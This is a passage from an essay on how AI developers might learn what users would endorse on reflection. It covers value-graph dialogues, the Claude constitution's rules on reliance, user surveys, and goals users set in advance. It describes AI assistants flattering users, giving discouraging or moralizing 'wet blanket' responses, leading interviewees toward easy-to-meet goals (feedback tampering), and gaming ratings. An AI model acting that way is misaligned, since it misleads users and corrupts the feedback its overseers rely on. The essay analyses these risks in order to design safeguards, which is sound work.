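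Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. 89.1 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their value had ended up in a fair position, even if others had judged another value wiser. But they gave these ratings soon after a chatbot had put their values into eloquent words, and people might rate such an account highly whether or not it is accurate.

The stories may also have swayed participants, because GPT-4 was instructed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result, and that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. A researcher could test this by giving half the participants a story that runs in the opposite direction and checking whether the arrow reverses.

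The trial did not include training a model on the graph, which was left for later work, so it can't show whether the resulting answers would be better. The method does offer a practical way to give the public a say in an assistant's goals, the subject of the critics' fourth claim. It helps less with their first claim, because a graph might show that most people think a chatbot should support a lonely user's friendships, but not whether a particular user's nightly conversations are replacing his friends.

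### Reflection in Claude's constitution

A developer can instead instruct its model to consider what users would want on reflection, without asking them. Anthropic does this in a document that it uses in training and treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude not to foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" unless this truly serves the person. It defines acceptable reliance as the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply provide it unless the user has said that they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while also showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

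Anthropic's rule on engagement is that Claude may hold people's interest only in the way "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" does. People go back to such friends "because they provide real positive value in our lives" and not out of compulsion. Neil Hunt's two Netflix subscribers differ in the same way, and counting return visits can't show which is which.

The word "would" means that Claude has to guess what the user would endorse. This is easy if a trainee has mentioned that he is trying to learn, but much harder if someone has asked for reassurance every night for a month without saying whether he minds doing so. Askell and colleagues also warn Claude against paternalism and against imposing its own idea of what is good for people, so a wrong guess in either direction would break the rules.

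Askell and colleagues concede that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes, and promise to report where it falls short. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution in an automated audit. It found that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 adhered better than Sonnet 4.6 and was markedly less sycophantic, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones. A single score for adherence might hide such a tradeoff.

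Some evidence suggests that training on such a document changes behavior. Anthropic lists training on texts about the constitution among the methods it found surprisingly effective against agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own with software tools acts against its developer's intentions. That situation is very different from a lonely person relying on a chatbot. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) describes a broader audit that divides Anthropic's document into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's equivalent into 197, then puts models under pressure in conversations of several turns. Such an audit can catch Claude flattering a test user or discouraging him from seeing friends, but it can't establish whether real users endorse their reliance, because nobody has asked them.

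The thumbs ratings of real users suggest the opposite. In every subject area they checked, Sharma and colleagues found high approval when people risked handing over their judgment to Claude. They warn that training on such ratings could create bad incentives. Rewarding thumbs-up ratings would sometimes conflict with a rule about healthy reliance.

A simple, direct test would be for Anthropic to ask a random sample of heavy users, some weeks after their conversations, whether they were content with how much they relied on Claude. It could then compare the answers across models, or with Claude's predictions about the same people.

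### Who would answer, and how honestly?

Few people might reply to such a survey. Milli and colleagues note that real platforms rarely observe stated preferences and so still rank mainly by engagement. But a developer that only wants to check its other signals needs far fewer answers than one that trains on them. With answers from a random sample of 1,000 users, it could estimate the share who regret their use to within about 3 percentage points. An earlier method by Milli and others relies on passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want, so a limited number of answers can help developers decide how far to trust the more plentiful behavioral data.

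Unrepresentative replies are a more serious problem. Suppose 20 percent of users regret how much they talk to an assistant, but they answer a survey half as often as everyone else. The survey will show only about 11 percent with that regret, and collecting more answers won't correct the error. Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Klingefjord and colleagues avoided this kind of imbalance by recruiting a representative sample, and a company can do the same if it pays participants. But if 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a representative sample of 500 would include only about ten of them, too few to say much about the group. A company would have to deliberately recruit more of its heaviest users.

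People who do answer may say what sounds respectable, as when someone claims to like documentaries but watches comedies. The Twitter study offers some reassurance. People who mainly wanted to look good might have asked for more tweets from the other side, or fewer attacks on it, but the study's participants did neither. In Klingefjord and colleagues' interviews, people described what they had paid attention to in choices they had actually made. This reduces the problem because it is harder to invent a plausible history than to endorse an admirable principle.

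A developer could also attach consequences to the user's answer. If a user says he wants an assistant that challenges him, the assistant could offer to do so for a week. Someone who said it only to sound open-minded would probably decline. If the user accepts but switches back on the second day, the result is ambiguous, because he may have been insincere or may have given in to temptation.

### When the assistant conducts the interview

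Both dialogue methods use a language model to help people put their wishes into words, and the model may supply some of those wishes itself. Blair and colleagues see this influence as a benefit, since some participants said the suggestions had refined their views. People learn from good questions, and a human interviewer would influence them too. But it can be hard to tell from a transcript whether someone learned something or was led.

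The risk grows if the model that conducts the interview is also rewarded for meeting the goals it produces. Suppose a user first says he wants to stop asking for reassurance at midnight, but after a few sympathetic questions decides he wants to feel supported. An assistant can satisfy the second goal far more easily, so training would favor questions that lead there. Williams and colleagues would call this feedback tampering, because the user's preference has changed. A company could reduce the incentive by using a separate interviewer model whose reward doesn't depend on the answers. To check whether the interviewer influenced the answers, it could also repeat some interviews with differently worded suggestions, or ask people again a week later without any help.

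### Why should the reflective self decide?

A philosophical objection remains even if users answer honestly and without being influenced. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users' deliberate preferences are their real ones. But people are no more themselves when planning than when acting, and their plans may be mistaken.

The Twitter study adds a reason for doubt, because deliberate preferences can be bad for other people. A study of Facebook by Agan and others found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to posts from their own race or religion, which suggested that favoring one's own group was largely automatic. Milli and colleagues found the reverse for political groups and suggest that political favoritism may be partly deliberate. A user might think carefully and still want an assistant that disparages his opponents, so knowing what users want on reflection doesn't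 determine what a company owes to everyone else.

There are two replies in defense of reflection. One is that people can make room for their impulses when they reflect, but don't consider their plans when they act on impulse. Someone can decide on reflection that he wants an hour of pointless chat every evening, and a developer that respects his judgment will provide it. The other reply uses Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of wisdom, which depends only on whether people who adopt a new value still feel a need for the old one, so it doesn't require one part of a person to outrank another. By that test, someone who resolves every Monday to give up late-night conversations and returns to them every Friday has not found a wiser value, and a company should be slow to enforce his resolution. His judgment deserves more weight if he repeats it on different days, knows the consequences and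 remains free to change it.

### The cost of a considered answer

Besides using surveys and dialogues, a developer can let users set a goal in advance, as ChatGPT users already do when they write custom instructions telling it to challenge them. The three methods differ in the resources they require and in how an assistant could raise its score without helping the user.

| | Survey after use | Reflective dialogue | Goal the user sets |
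|---|---|---|---|
| User's time | Under a minute | 15 to 18 minutes in the two studies | A sentence, with occasional changes |
| What the developer learns | Whether the user is satisfied | Which standard he applies, and why | What he wants from later conversations |
| How an assistant could game it | Flatter him before he answers | Lead him to a standard that is easy to meet | Appear to comply, or persuade him to drop the goal |
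| Main protection | Ask weeks later | Use a separate interviewer and repeat the questions | Fix the goal beforehand and check progress independently |

Dialogues are affordable for a large AI company if their purpose is to set a shared default. Klingefjord and colleagues' 500 participants spent about 125 hours in total, at 15 minutes each, which would cost £1,500 at the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid. Covering a thousand kinds of question instead of three would cost about £500,000 in participants' time at the same rate. The interviews used roughly 17.5 million tokens in total, while Cursor collects billions for a single training cycle. A personal dialogue for everyone would be much less practical, since sixteen minutes with each of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025 would take more than 130 million hours of their time.

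A goal set in advance takes the least effort to collect and is the hardest for an assistant to influence, because the user states it before seeing any answers. But someone must later judge whether the assistant helped the user reach it. The trainee programmer, for example, wants to learn to write database queries. If he rates his own progress after each session, an assistant can raise the rating by praising him while it writes most of the code. If the developer instead gives him a short exercise each month to complete without help, praise won't improve the result. Few goals are this easy to test. For a user who wants to feel less alone, the developer would have to rely on a later survey, with its uncertainties.
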